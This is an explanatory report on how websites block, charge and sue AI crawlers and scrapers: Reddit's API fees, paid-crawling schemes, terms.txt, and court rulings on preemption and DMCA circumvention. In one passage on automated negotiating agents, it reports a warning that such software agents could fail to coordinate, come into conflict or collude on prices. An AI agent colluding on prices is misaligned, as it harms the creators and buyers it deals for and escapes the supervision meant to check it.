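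The team also tested Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" button on their own site. It stopped 17 AI crawlers, but Cloudflare didn't publish the list, so customers couldn't easily tell which ones it missed. Of the popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the team could determine, 5.7% had switched it on. Owners of small sites often depend on what their hosting company offers. Of the services popular with artists, Weebly rejected ClaudeBot and Bytespider, while ArtStation and Carbonmade put all automated visitors through a test.

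Some fetchers are much harder to recognise. In the 2026 test, xAI's fetcher presented itself as a browser on a Mac and sent a median of six requests for each question, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the requests by hand and traced only 38 to hosting providers, so blocking every data centre would have missed most of them. When the server answered that a page was forbidden or missing, xAI's fetcher still sent between 4 and 14 requests for it, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's each sent one.

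Cloudflare accused Perplexity of similar conduct in August 2025. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts Cloudflare's report that Perplexity used undeclared crawler names and changed networks to reach sites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity's conduct is disputed, but either way, a server can't verify a crawler's identity from its name alone.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signed requests, would let sites detect crawlers that use another crawler's name. A crawler's operator publishes a cryptographic key on its own website and signs each request with the matching secret key. The server then checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can copy the name GPTBot but can't produce OpenAI's signature. An IETF working group adopted the scheme as a standards document in September 2026, but it isn't yet a finished standard. A signature identifies the sender but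 doesn't show how the sender will use the page, and a scraper that wants to stay anonymous can leave its requests unsigned. Signatures will therefore be more useful for admitting trusted crawlers than for catching the others. To exclude anonymous scrapers, an owner would have to reject unsigned software generally, which might block people too.

Cloudflare has gone further than the question it began asking owners of new domains in July 2025. Chowdhury reports that, for domains that join from 15 September 2026, it blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner objects. If a crawler has several purposes, Cloudflare applies the rule for the most restricted one, so a company can't get a training crawler past the block by also using it for search.

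Strict blocking also shuts out visitors that few owners object to. In the 2024 survey, 1,487 of the 10,000 popular sites rejected the researchers' automated browser whatever name it used, so the team had to exclude them. Researchers who rely on Common Crawl likewise lose the sites that bar its crawler, CCBot. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that robots.txt rules favour the major search engines, and an owner who admits only well-known crawlers keeps out new search engines, which need access to become known. An AI company with a large budget can sign its requests or negotiate for access, but a university library or a two-person search company may have nobody to do either.

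### The visitors a site may lose

A site that blocks a crawler used only to collect training data should lose almost no visitors, because such a crawler doesn't send any. But according to PPC Land, under OpenAI's rules a site that blocks AI search by refusing both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User gives up its place in ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages when a user asks.

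How much that place is worth depends on how many people click through. Cloudflare publishes the number of pages each company's crawlers request for every visitor the company sends. In figures that Chowdhury collected for mid-2026, Google's ratio was about five to one, Perplexity's was near 190 and OpenAI's was in the high hundreds. Anthropic's fell from 286,000 in January 2025 to below 2,000 in July 2026. These ratios probably make AI companies look somewhat worse than they are, because visits from their mobile apps often don't identify where the visitor came from and because Cloudflare sells tools for blocking their crawlers. But even Perplexity's ratio would have to be overstated nearly fortyfold to match Google's.

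These numbers suggest that publishers would lose little by refusing AI companies other than Google, but the best-known attempt to measure the loss found more. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared news publishers that barred AI crawlers in robots.txt with others that didn't. By PPC Land's account, the blockers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The loss appeared in records of people's browsing, so it wasn't just a drop in bot visits. Missing links in chatbots are unlikely to account for all of it, since Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic by the estimate Chowdhury cites. Publishers that chose to block may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their readership. The result gives newspapers a reason to watch their traffic after blocking, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a forum or a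 shop would lose.

Site owners have the most to lose from refusing Google. Googlebot collects pages both for ordinary search results and for the AI summaries that Google places above them, so a site that blocks it disappears from both. Disallowing Google-Extended, a separate name for refusing AI training, doesn't keep pages out of the summaries, because Google treats them as part of search. Apple similarly has one crawler and a separate name, Applebot-Extended, for refusing training. Liu and colleagues explain that network blocking can't separate search from training, because a server can only admit Googlebot or reject it. Once Googlebot has the page, the owner depends on Google to respect the distinction.

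AI summaries in search results appear to reduce the number of visitors that search sends to sites. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

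Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Google may show them more often for simple questions, which people would have settled from the results page anyway. Chowdhury also notes that Pew identified who had seen a summary by rerunning the searches later, when Google may have shown something different. Even so, people follow a summary's source link in one visit in a hundred, which does little to make up for their clicking ordinary results half as often.

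A single site can't escape this by refusing. If the home-repair forum blocked Googlebot, Google could still answer the question about the radiator valve from another site's page, and the forum would lose the clicks it still gets. Refusal would put pressure on Google only if many sites with hard-to-replace content refused together, and each would lose search visitors while waiting for the others to join.

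Publishers have therefore taken the matter to competition authorities and courts. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in Washington in September 2025, arguing that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply content for its AI summaries. Google called the claims meritless and said the summaries send visitors to a wider range of sites. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into the same issue that December. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of the summaries while remaining in search results.

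## Charging for access through API fees and paid crawling

A site that can block a crawler can also charge it for access. Platforms such as Reddit have charged through an API, which supplies posts to other companies' software in a machine-readable form. Sites without an API can try to charge crawlers for ordinary web pages. Reddit's API has led to contracts worth tens of millions of dollars a year, while paid crawling is still mostly in trials.

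### How an API fee works

To use an API, a developer registers an app and receives a key, a code that the app must send with every request. The key lets the platform count each customer's requests and cut off anyone who exceeds a limit or breaks the rules. Reddit's free tier allows 100 requests a minute for each registered app, which is enough for a small moderation bot but far too few for an app with hundreds of thousands of users. Above that limit, the developer pays per request.

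Charging per request raises little money from AI developers, because they can copy a post once and keep it, while an app sends new requests whenever somebody opens it. In 2023 Reddit set a price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests. At that price, fetching a billion posts one at a time would cost $240,000, yet Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year. Google pays more because Reddit's API terms let developers show posts in an app but not train models on them, so an AI developer that wants permission to train has to negotiate a separate contract.

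### The Reddit dispute of 2023

Reddit had offered its API for free since 2008. Outside developers used it to build apps for reading the site and tools for the volunteers who moderate its forums. AI developers used it to collect posts for training models. In April 2023, while preparing to list on the stock market, Reddit announced that heavy users of the API would have to pay. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit didn't need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free (Fortune, 2023).

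The 24-cent fee applied only above the free limit. According to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*, Huffman said 90% of apps fell below it. Moderation bots and some apps for disabled users were also exempt.

Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, was far above the limit. SlashGear's *Reddit Joins Twitter In Squeezing Devs With Unreasonable Fees* reports that it made 7 billion requests a month, so the bill would have been:

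7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year

Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, calculated that the average paying subscriber made more than 300 requests a day, which would cost $2.50 a month. A few rival apps survived by charging subscriptions, but Selig considered the price unreasonable. In a post quoted in *Reddit to Charge for API* (Tsai, 2023), he compared it with what he paid the image site Imgur. Imgur charged $166 for 50 million requests, while Reddit wanted $12,000 for the same number, about 72 times as much. Reddit disputed the $20 million estimate, and a spokesman said the price was comparable to Reddit's own costs.

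Reddit's fee was a poor fit for its announced purpose of charging AI companies, since the best-known bill went to the maker of Apollo, a reading app. The single price per request didn't distinguish between app makers and AI companies. Reddit may also have wanted Apollo's users in its own app, where it could show them advertisements.

On 12 June, thousands of subreddits went private or stopped accepting posts. Moderators had planned a 48-hour blackout, but many extended it, and more than 7,000 subreddits eventually took part. Many moderators did their unpaid work through the apps that were about to close. Huffman told the Associated Press that the company wasn't negotiating, according to Fortune (2023). Reddit's administrators then warned that moderators who kept their forums closed could be replaced. Some moderators reopened their forums, while others allowed only jokes or labelled their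 forums as adult content to keep advertisers away.

Apollo and several other apps shut down on 30 June. On 21 July, Reddit took control of a men's fashion forum, one of the forums still protesting. Reddit never lowered its API price, and it had announced its main exemptions before the blackout began.

### Reddit's contracts with AI developers

Reddit's prospectus, published in February 2024, gave the first official figures for its data sales. The company had signed contracts that January worth $203 million over two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. It didn't give a price for each customer, and the figure of $60 million a year for Google comes from press reports. OpenAI signed a contract in May 2024 for a sum that neither company disclosed. According to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission*, the licences forbid the AI companies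 from aiming advertisements directly at Reddit's users.

Reddit reports these sales as part of "other revenue", which also includes smaller items such as users' purchases. Reddit (2025) reported other revenue of $36 million for the third quarter of 2025, up 7% on the year before. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, gives $43 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $48 million for the third, up 35% in a year. These are among the most reliable figures for what anyone earns from selling web content to AI developers, because Reddit is a listed company and has to publish accounts. Its advertising revenue was much larger, at $847 million in the third quarter of 2026.

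That imbalance weakens Reddit's bargaining position with Google. If Google pays $60 million a year, its licence brings in $15 million a quarter, less than 2% of Reddit's advertising revenue. Some of that advertising revenue depends on visitors from Google. Reddit told shareholders in October 2026 that search traffic had fallen "meaningfully", and that its daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. People who log in account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, so losing search visitors would reduce revenue less than their number suggests. Even so, a 2% fall in advertising revenue would cost Reddit more than Google's licence brings in.

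The licence is now close to expiry. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit was reviewing whether to renew it and had discussed cutting off Google's access for AI. Reddit's shares fell sharply the next day. The most detailed account outside the *Journal* is a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *AI侵蚀媒体流量！Reddit评估6000万谷歌合作协议，路透社拟屏蔽爬虫* (2026). It adds that Reuters and USA Today were also considering blocking Google's crawler. The headline of International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) suggests that Reddit has already decided, but if Reddit wants a better price, it has good reason to let Google think it might leave.

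Reddit is closing the ways software can read its site without a contract. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, sets out the timetable the company announced in September. Reddit stopped taking new requests for public API access on 31 October. RSS feeds, which let software collect a forum's newest posts without logging in, were to end on 13 November. Reddit will begin removing unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and close public API access in March. Bots and moderation tools must move to Devvit, Reddit's own platform for apps, and only partners with written agreements can keep using the API.

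This settles whether Reddit meant its new developer platform for apps like Apollo or saw them as a leftover from the past, a question Selig (2023) emailed to Huffman a month before the blackout. It is also stricter than Reddit's plan of August 2026, which would have kept limited public access.

Reddit's public website may also close to anonymous readers. According to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, Reddit planned to start testing login-only access in the last quarter of 2026. Huffman gave three reasons: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and protection from scraping. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds only two of them believable. A login wall would make Reddit's data scarcer and so easier to sell. It would also shut out readers who came to check one answer and any search engine that hasn't made a deal with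 Reddit.

### X's prices and academic research

Twitter, now called X, began charging for its API a few months before Reddit. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the aim was to stop automated spam. In his post, Selig put Twitter's price at $42,000 for 50 million tweets, or 84 cents per 1,000. Reddit charged 24 cents per 1,000 requests, and each request could return a whole list of posts, so the gap in price per post was even wider.

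Academic researchers lost the most. Twitter had previously let approved researchers collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. At the new rate, the same tweets would have cost $8,400 a month, but access on that scale was sold only in packages starting at about $42,000. Few university departments can afford that. Some projects stopped, and others moved to different platforms.

Since June 2025, X's developer terms have prohibited using its posts to train large AI models. By then X belonged to the same company as xAI, so the ban kept the posts from xAI's competitors.

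Reddit initially treated researchers better, with Huffman promising in 2023 to keep the API free for academic work. Researchers are now among those who must move to Devvit or obtain an agreement before March. On both platforms, the measures aimed at AI companies have hurt people with less money the most.

### Paying by the page

Most sites are too small to have an API or a sales department. Paid crawling is meant to let them charge without negotiating, by adding a price to the ordinary exchange between a crawler and a server:

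1. The crawler requests a page and identifies itself.
2. The server checks the crawler's identity and looks up the owner's rule for it, which may be to allow, charge or block.
3. If the rule is to charge, the server withholds the page and replies with HTTP status 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
4. The crawler either repeats the request with an agreement to pay or leaves.
5. If it agrees, the server sends the page and records the charge.

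HTTP has reserved status code 402 for payments since the 1990s, but the web never adopted a standard way to use it. Cloudflare started using the code in July 2025 for Pay Per Crawl, which began as a private trial. Cloudflare identifies the crawlers, collects the money and passes it to the site's owner, so sites and crawler operators don't need accounts with each other.

A year later, according to Chowdhury, Cloudflare began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content appears in an AI answer. Cloudflare reasoned that the number of fetches is a poor guide to value, since one page may supply thousands of answers and another none. The company calls the new scheme an experiment, and its first partners are Ceramic.ai and You.com, both much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

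Under payment by use, an AI company pays a site's owner each time it shows the site's content to a user. The owner has to trust the company's count, because the site's own server records only fetches. Payment by use also doesn't cover training, because nobody can trace a model's answer to one forum post in its training data.

TollBit redirects bots from a publisher's pages to a separate address where they can buy access. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, lets a site's owner add a link in robots.txt to a machine-readable file of licence terms. The terms may allow free use, require attribution or a subscription, or set a price per crawl or per answer. A collective organisation can negotiate for all its members, much as music societies do for songwriters. RSL doesn't block crawlers itself, so a site still needs a server or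 a network such as Cloudflare to turn away those that don't pay.

Microsoft introduced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set terms there, and AI companies buy content to use in answers. A marketplace spares small publishers the work of finding buyers, but its operator controls the records used to calculate payments and may also be one of the biggest buyers.

### The terms.txt proposal

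Cloudflare can enforce a price only for sites on its network. Someone who runs an independent server has only robots.txt, which can't state a price. In September 2026 Chowdhury proposed a way for such owners to set and enforce charges themselves. They would publish a file called terms.txt, with a rule for each part of the site and each purpose. The home-repair forum's file might include these lines:

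```
Path: /threads/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search     allow
Purpose: research   allow
Purpose: archive    allow
Purpose: train-ai   charge 0.002 USD/request
```

A crawler signs its request, as in Web Bot Auth, and declares a purpose. It pays by attaching a voucher bought in advance from a payment service. The server checks the signature, purpose and voucher, then sends the page with a signed receipt. Without a valid voucher, a training crawler gets a 402 response and the price. Each receipt goes into a log in which later entries depend on earlier ones, so neither side can change the record undetected.

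Unlike robots.txt, the file can distinguish between purposes, so owners could charge commercial developers and still give researchers and archives free access. Charging for access might then leave more of the web open than blocking does now.

Charging for access adds little work for the server. In Chowdhury's prototype, a paid request took 0.65 milliseconds longer than an ordinary one, and a refusal for lack of payment took 0.37 milliseconds longer. The tests ran on one machine, without real internet traffic.

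The harder problem is the line "Unsigned: allow", which Chowdhury's example uses for ordinary articles. It lets people read the forum in a browser, since browsers don't sign their requests. But a scraper can also leave out the signature and take every thread without paying the fee that an honest training crawler would pay. The owner can refuse unsigned requests, but then has to find another way to admit human readers. Chowdhury accepts that the scheme can't stop anonymous scraping, and relies on rewards for signing, such as access to paid content. A crawler may also sign a false declaration of purpose, though the signed declaration would help the owner in a later dispute.

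### What a forum could earn

Suppose the forum has 50,000 pages and five AI developers' training crawlers each fetch every page four times a year. That makes a million requests. At $0.002 each, the illustrative price in Chowdhury's example, the forum would earn $2,000 a year if every crawler paid. The income falls quickly if they don't:

| What the crawlers do | Paid requests a year | Forum's income |
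|---|---|---|
| All five pay for every request | 1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Two pay and three leave | 400,000 | $800 |
| Two pay, but fetch each page only once a year | 100,000 | $200 |
| All five use Common Crawl's copy instead | 0 | $0 |

In the best case, each developer pays the forum $400 a year. No large AI company would find that expensive, so the forum could ask for more if its answers were hard to replace. At two cents a page, it would earn $20,000 if no developer left. But developers could respond by crawling less often, as in the third row.

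Live requests offer a steadier income because they recur with every question. If chatbots fetched 1,000 of the forum's pages a day to answer users' questions, and their operators paid one cent per fetch, the forum would earn $3,650 a year.

Neither sum is close to what a large platform can negotiate. At $0.002 a page, Reddit would need 30 billion paid requests a year, about 82 million a day, to match the $60 million that Google reportedly pays. Direct contracts are also common. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, report about 280 content licences between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026. There is much less evidence of payment per crawl. Cloudflare's change of plan after a year suggests that charging per fetch hadn't worked well enough to keep, though the company said it objected to the unit of payment.

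As another way to bring small creators into the market, Jurcys and Fenwick suggest software agents that negotiate access, credit and payment for them. An agent could deal with hundreds of AI companies at almost no cost, which no small creator would do by hand. They also warn that such agents could fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude on prices, and would need supervision. Cheaper negotiation also wouldn't help creators whose work AI companies can already get for free.

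### When a price can hold

Crawlers will pay only if sites can identify them, keep out those that don't pay, and prevent them from getting the same content elsewhere.

The major training crawlers are the easiest to identify. GPTBot and ClaudeBot use their own names and obeyed robots.txt in tests, so a site can quote their operators a price. By contrast, xAI's fetcher posed as an ordinary browser when Chen and colleagues tested it. Charging for access gives other companies a reason to disguise their crawlers too, since they may then avoid paying.

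Sites on networks such as Cloudflare's can usually enforce a block against crawlers they recognise. Google is the main exception, because Googlebot collects pages for search and AI in the same visit. If Google refused to pay, most publishers would lose more from reduced search traffic than they could earn from the fee. Reddit can at least consider the risk because most of its income comes from logged-in users.

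Free copies are the biggest obstacle to charging for access. The forum's old threads are already in Common Crawl, and anyone can download old Reddit posts in the Dolma corpus. New posts can leak as well. Reddit (2025) alleges in a lawsuit that three scraping companies bypassed its defences and Google's to collect its posts. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports that Reddit accuses the companies of taking the posts from Google's search results to resell, and Perplexity of buying from at least one of them. SerpApi, one of the defendants, argues in *Reddit promised its users an open internet then it closed the door* that Reddit had shut out every search crawler except Google's in 2024. If both accounts are right, the companies got the posts through the only search engine that Reddit still allowed to crawl its site.

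A site therefore has the best chance of continuing to charge for access if it can require a login and its material is new and goes out of date quickly. A chatbot can't use last year's archive to answer a question about this morning's news, and its developer may have to pay again for tomorrow's news. The plumber's instructions for freeing a valve, by contrast, will be just as useful in ten years, and copies are already available at no charge.

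## Platform lawsuits over contract terms and circumvention

When a platform can't keep out scrapers that refuse to pay, it can sue them. Under American law, only the owner or exclusive licensee of a copyright can sue for infringement. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence. Reddit and other platforms have therefore sued over how scrapers obtained the content, arguing that the scrapers broke a site's terms, burdened its servers or bypassed its barriers.

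Some of these claims also avoid fair use, the AI developers' best defence, which applies to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. A platform that wins on its terms of service could therefore block copying that copyright law allows.

### State claims and the preemption test

Contract and property claims arise under state law, but section 301 of the federal Copyright Act prevents states from creating substitutes for copyright. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, sets out the two-part test for whether a state claim does this. A judge asks whether copyright covers that kind of content, and whether the claim asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. If both answers are yes, federal law preempts the claim, and the claim fails. To survive, a claim must depend on an "extra element"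 that makes it different in nature from infringement.

Suppose a home-repair forum sues a company that scraped its threads. If the forum complains only that the company profited from the copied text, its claim is in substance a copyright claim. If it complains that the company's requests knocked its server offline, the claim isn't about copying, because the harm would have been the same if the company had discarded every page. A claim that the company broke a promise not to scrape is harder to classify. Breaking a promise is more than copying, but the promise was not to copy. American judges disagree about such cases.

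### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped posts to train Claude. Reddit alleges 100,000 visits by the bots and makes five claims, all under state law. On 3 July, Anthropic moved the case to federal court, where copyright cases belong. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, Anthropic argued that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the case wasn't about copyright at all.

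Judge Trina Thompson sided with Reddit in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. She accepted that copyright probably covers Reddit's content, but found that every claim required an element beyond those of copyright infringement, so federal copyright law did not preempt them. The last column of the table below draws on two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) and Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

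| Claim | What the platform must prove, in brief | Extra element Thompson found |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The scraper accepted the site's terms, broke them and caused a loss | The user agreement's limits on commercial scraping |
| Trespass to chattels | The scraper interfered with the platform's servers and impaired them | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Unjust enrichment | The scraper gained at the platform's expense and it would be unfair to let it keep the gain | Bypassing safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance |
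| Interference with contract | The scraper knew of the platform's contracts with others and deliberately disrupted them | Users' privacy, which Reddit had promised to protect |
| Unfair competition | The scraper used an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | The same conduct as for unjust enrichment |

The order decides which court will hear the case, not whether Anthropic did anything wrong. Thompson was relying on Reddit's allegations when she wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, and that Reddit had shown that Anthropic knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users. Rijo reported in late September 2026 that Anthropic still hadn't had to answer those allegations on the merits. The rules on moving cases also favoured Reddit, since a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt that it belongs in federal court.

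Anthropic can therefore still contest the contract in state court. At the March hearing, its lawyer called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain". Anyone can read much of Reddit without clicking "I agree", and American courts usually enforce terms that visitors haven't expressly accepted only against those who knew or should have known about them. Anthropic would find it harder to dispute what the terms mean because, according to the transcript, its lawyer agreed with Thompson that they allow bots but prohibit scraping.

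### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Two years earlier, in May 2024, another judge in the same federal district, William Alsup, had dismissed a very similar case. X had sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells public web data. Its claims included breach of contract, trespass and unfair business practices. The trespass claim failed because X hadn't plausibly alleged that Bright Data's requests impaired X's servers.

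Alsup found that copyright law preempted the claims about copying and selling posts because those claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law as a whole. He didn't rely on the test in section 301. X's users keep the copyright in their posts, and many want the posts to spread. If X could use its terms to forbid copying, it would have the power of a copyright owner over posts it doesn't own, and could forbid even copying that counts as fair use.

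This reasoning applies to much of Reddit's contract claim, because Reddit also holds only a non-exclusive licence. Reddit's claims about user privacy and strain on its servers are safer, since neither depends on a right to control copying. Its unjust enrichment claim is probably the weakest. Thompson allowed it to proceed, but a New York judge dismissed Reddit's similar claim against SerpApi and Perplexity four months later. Another New York judge had already found an unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI preempted, in line with earlier rulings on AI training, as Sookman (2025) notes in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*.

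### Circumvention, and why robots.txt isn't a lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives platforms a federal claim that section 301 can't preempt. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films and software. One provision forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and another forbids supplying tools or services for doing so. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, even if they don't own the work. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

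A measure such as a password counts as an access control if visitors ordinarily have to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Judge Sidney Stein ruled in December 2025 that robots.txt does not meet this test, in a suit against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, the publisher of *PCMag* and *Mashable*. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Sookman describes this as the first ruling on the question in AI copyright litigation. It doesn't bind other judges, but it will be hard to argue against, because a crawler can ignore robots.txt and reach the work without getting past any barrier.

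A site owner who wants to bring a circumvention claim needs a barrier on the server. Two lawsuits have tested whether websites' barriers against bots are enough. Both concern SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025 to keep automated software out of its search results. When a search comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends a small program that requests information about the browser. An ordinary browser returns it without the user noticing, but software sending searches in bulk usually can't. Google alleges that SerpApi, which sells copies of search results, solves this challenge once and shares the resulting permission with machines around the world.

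### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York in October 2025. Reddit alleges that the scraping companies bypassed Google's defences to collect almost three billion search results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. To find out where Perplexity got Reddit posts, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Reddit says the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

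In its motion, Perplexity argued that the DMCA doesn't make a company liable for merely buying scraped data, and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). SerpApi argued that a technological measure can't control access to a page that any human can open.

Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected most of these arguments. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported the ruling on 31 July 2026, and Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the fullest summary. Engelmayer reasoned that a barrier can control access even if it admits most people, and compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens for residents but not for visitors. He found it plausible that some Reddit excerpts in Google's results are creative enough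 for copyright protection, since they run to several sentences. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them through SerpApi's tool.

The copyright owner's authority was the hardest requirement to meet, because neither Reddit nor Google owns most of the posts. Reddit (2026) argued in its brief that copyright holders don't have to help design or run the measure. Engelmayer agreed that general permission to control access is enough. He traced that permission from users to Reddit through the user agreement, and from Reddit to Google through their partnership contract, which restricts use of the posts and requires Google to protect them.

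Engelmayer dismissed three of Reddit's claims. He dismissed the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because both were essentially about copying, and he didn't accept that bypassing SearchGuard supplied an extra element. Thompson had treated similar conduct by Anthropic as an extra element. The third claim was under a separate part of section 1201 that covers tools for defeating copy protection. Engelmayer dismissed it because SearchGuard controls who gets a page but not what they do with it. The rest of the case continues, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

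### Google v. SerpApi

Google brought a circumvention suit against SerpApi in California in December 2025, and has so far lost twice. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the news of Engelmayer's ruling. Google had described its results as public information arranged by relevance, sometimes accompanied by a "Knowledge Panel", a box that may contain licensed pictures. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, this description damaged Google's case. The DMCA protects only access to copyrighted works, so Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims over results that contained no copyrighted works. She dismissed the claims over licensed material because Google hadn't described any licence terms that authorised SearchGuard, but she let Google revise them.

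Google filed a new complaint in August, relying on its contract with Reddit, two unnamed licensing partners and its own privacy policy. On 9 November, Gonzalez Rogers found that none of these showed the owners' permission, as Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports. She gave Google until 30 November to try again, or the dismissal would become final. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge hasn't ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

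The two judges agree on more than the outcomes suggest:

| Issue | Engelmayer, in Reddit's case | Gonzalez Rogers, in Google's case |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Does disguising bots to pass SearchGuard count as circumvention? | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Do the results contain copyrighted works? | Plausibly, in Reddit excerpts | Not in ordinary results as Google described them; sometimes in licensed material |
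| Did the copyright owners authorise SearchGuard? | Plausibly, through Reddit's agreements | Google hasn't shown it |

According to Search Engine Journal, Gonzalez Rogers held that an access control doesn't have to target only copyrighted material. She didn't object to SearchGuard as the wrong kind of barrier. Part of the difference comes from the companies' complaints. Reddit described creative posts, some written by its own staff, while Google described links and facts.

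The judges' disagreement over authority is harder to explain away. Both considered Reddit's contract with Google, but only Engelmayer thought it helped to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. Reddit could use its user agreement to connect the contract to the people who wrote the posts. Google quoted a term forbidding it to let third parties extract and sell the licensed content, but a promise from Google to Reddit isn't obviously permission from a user. If an appeal court takes the stricter view, platforms will need clearer permission from contributors before they can use section 1201 to protect posts.

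A small forum could prepare for either outcome by putting its threads behind a bot test and adding a term in which members authorise it to control automated access to their posts. The minimum damages might then make a lawsuit worthwhile. A thousand proven acts of circumvention would bring at least $200,000, a hundred times what the forum in the earlier example could expect from a year of paid crawling. The forum would still have to identify the scraper and pay for the case.

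### The dispute over public pages

The technology writer Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that Reddit is suing over posts it doesn't own, which the scrapers took from Google's site rather than Reddit's. He warns that a win for Reddit would endanger search engines and archives, which also depend on automated copying. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (2026), he adds that companies have already used section 1201 against makers of printer ink and garage door openers, products that have little to do with copyright. SerpApi (2026) accuses Reddit of trying to make money from what people posted publicly and for free.

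The possible damages support the critics' case. SerpApi calculates that damages would total $7.06 trillion at the minimum of $200 per violation, using Google's own count of violations, according to Novaknown. SerpApi has about 42 employees and a few million dollars in revenue. Google's position is also awkward because it built its search engine by copying other people's sites. Meredith Rose of the non-profit Public Knowledge said that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". To win, Google has to argue that its results contain a lot of other people's copyrighted work.

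Google and Reddit reply that scraping does real harm. Google says that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of fake searches a day, and that SearchGuard cost millions of dollars to build. Reddit's best argument is still that its licensees must remove posts that users delete, while scrapers have not agreed to do so. Engelmayer found that the ability to delete posts helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility, and that bypassing Reddit's protections could plausibly damage its reputation.

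The deletion argument justifies less than Reddit is asking for. Requiring AI companies to remove deleted posts would protect the users who deleted them, without letting Reddit charge for posts that other users are happy to leave public. Reddit also wants compensation for the licence fees it says it lost when Perplexity used SerpApi instead of signing a contract, but its claims don't entitle users to a share.

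But the critics' preferred outcome wouldn't necessarily keep the web open, because a platform that can't enforce its terms or its bot tests in court can still put everything behind a login. Reddit planned its login-only test while its lawsuits were under way, so its pages might not stay public even if it wins.

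## Fair use and the American copyright cases

Reddit can't sue for infringement over its users' posts, but authors and publishers can sue over work they own. AI developers usually answer that training is fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. If they are right, a developer owes the author nothing for training on a lawfully obtained copy. In June 2025, two trial judges accepted the defence for chatbot models, one of them reluctantly. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected it for a legal search engine.

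### The four factors

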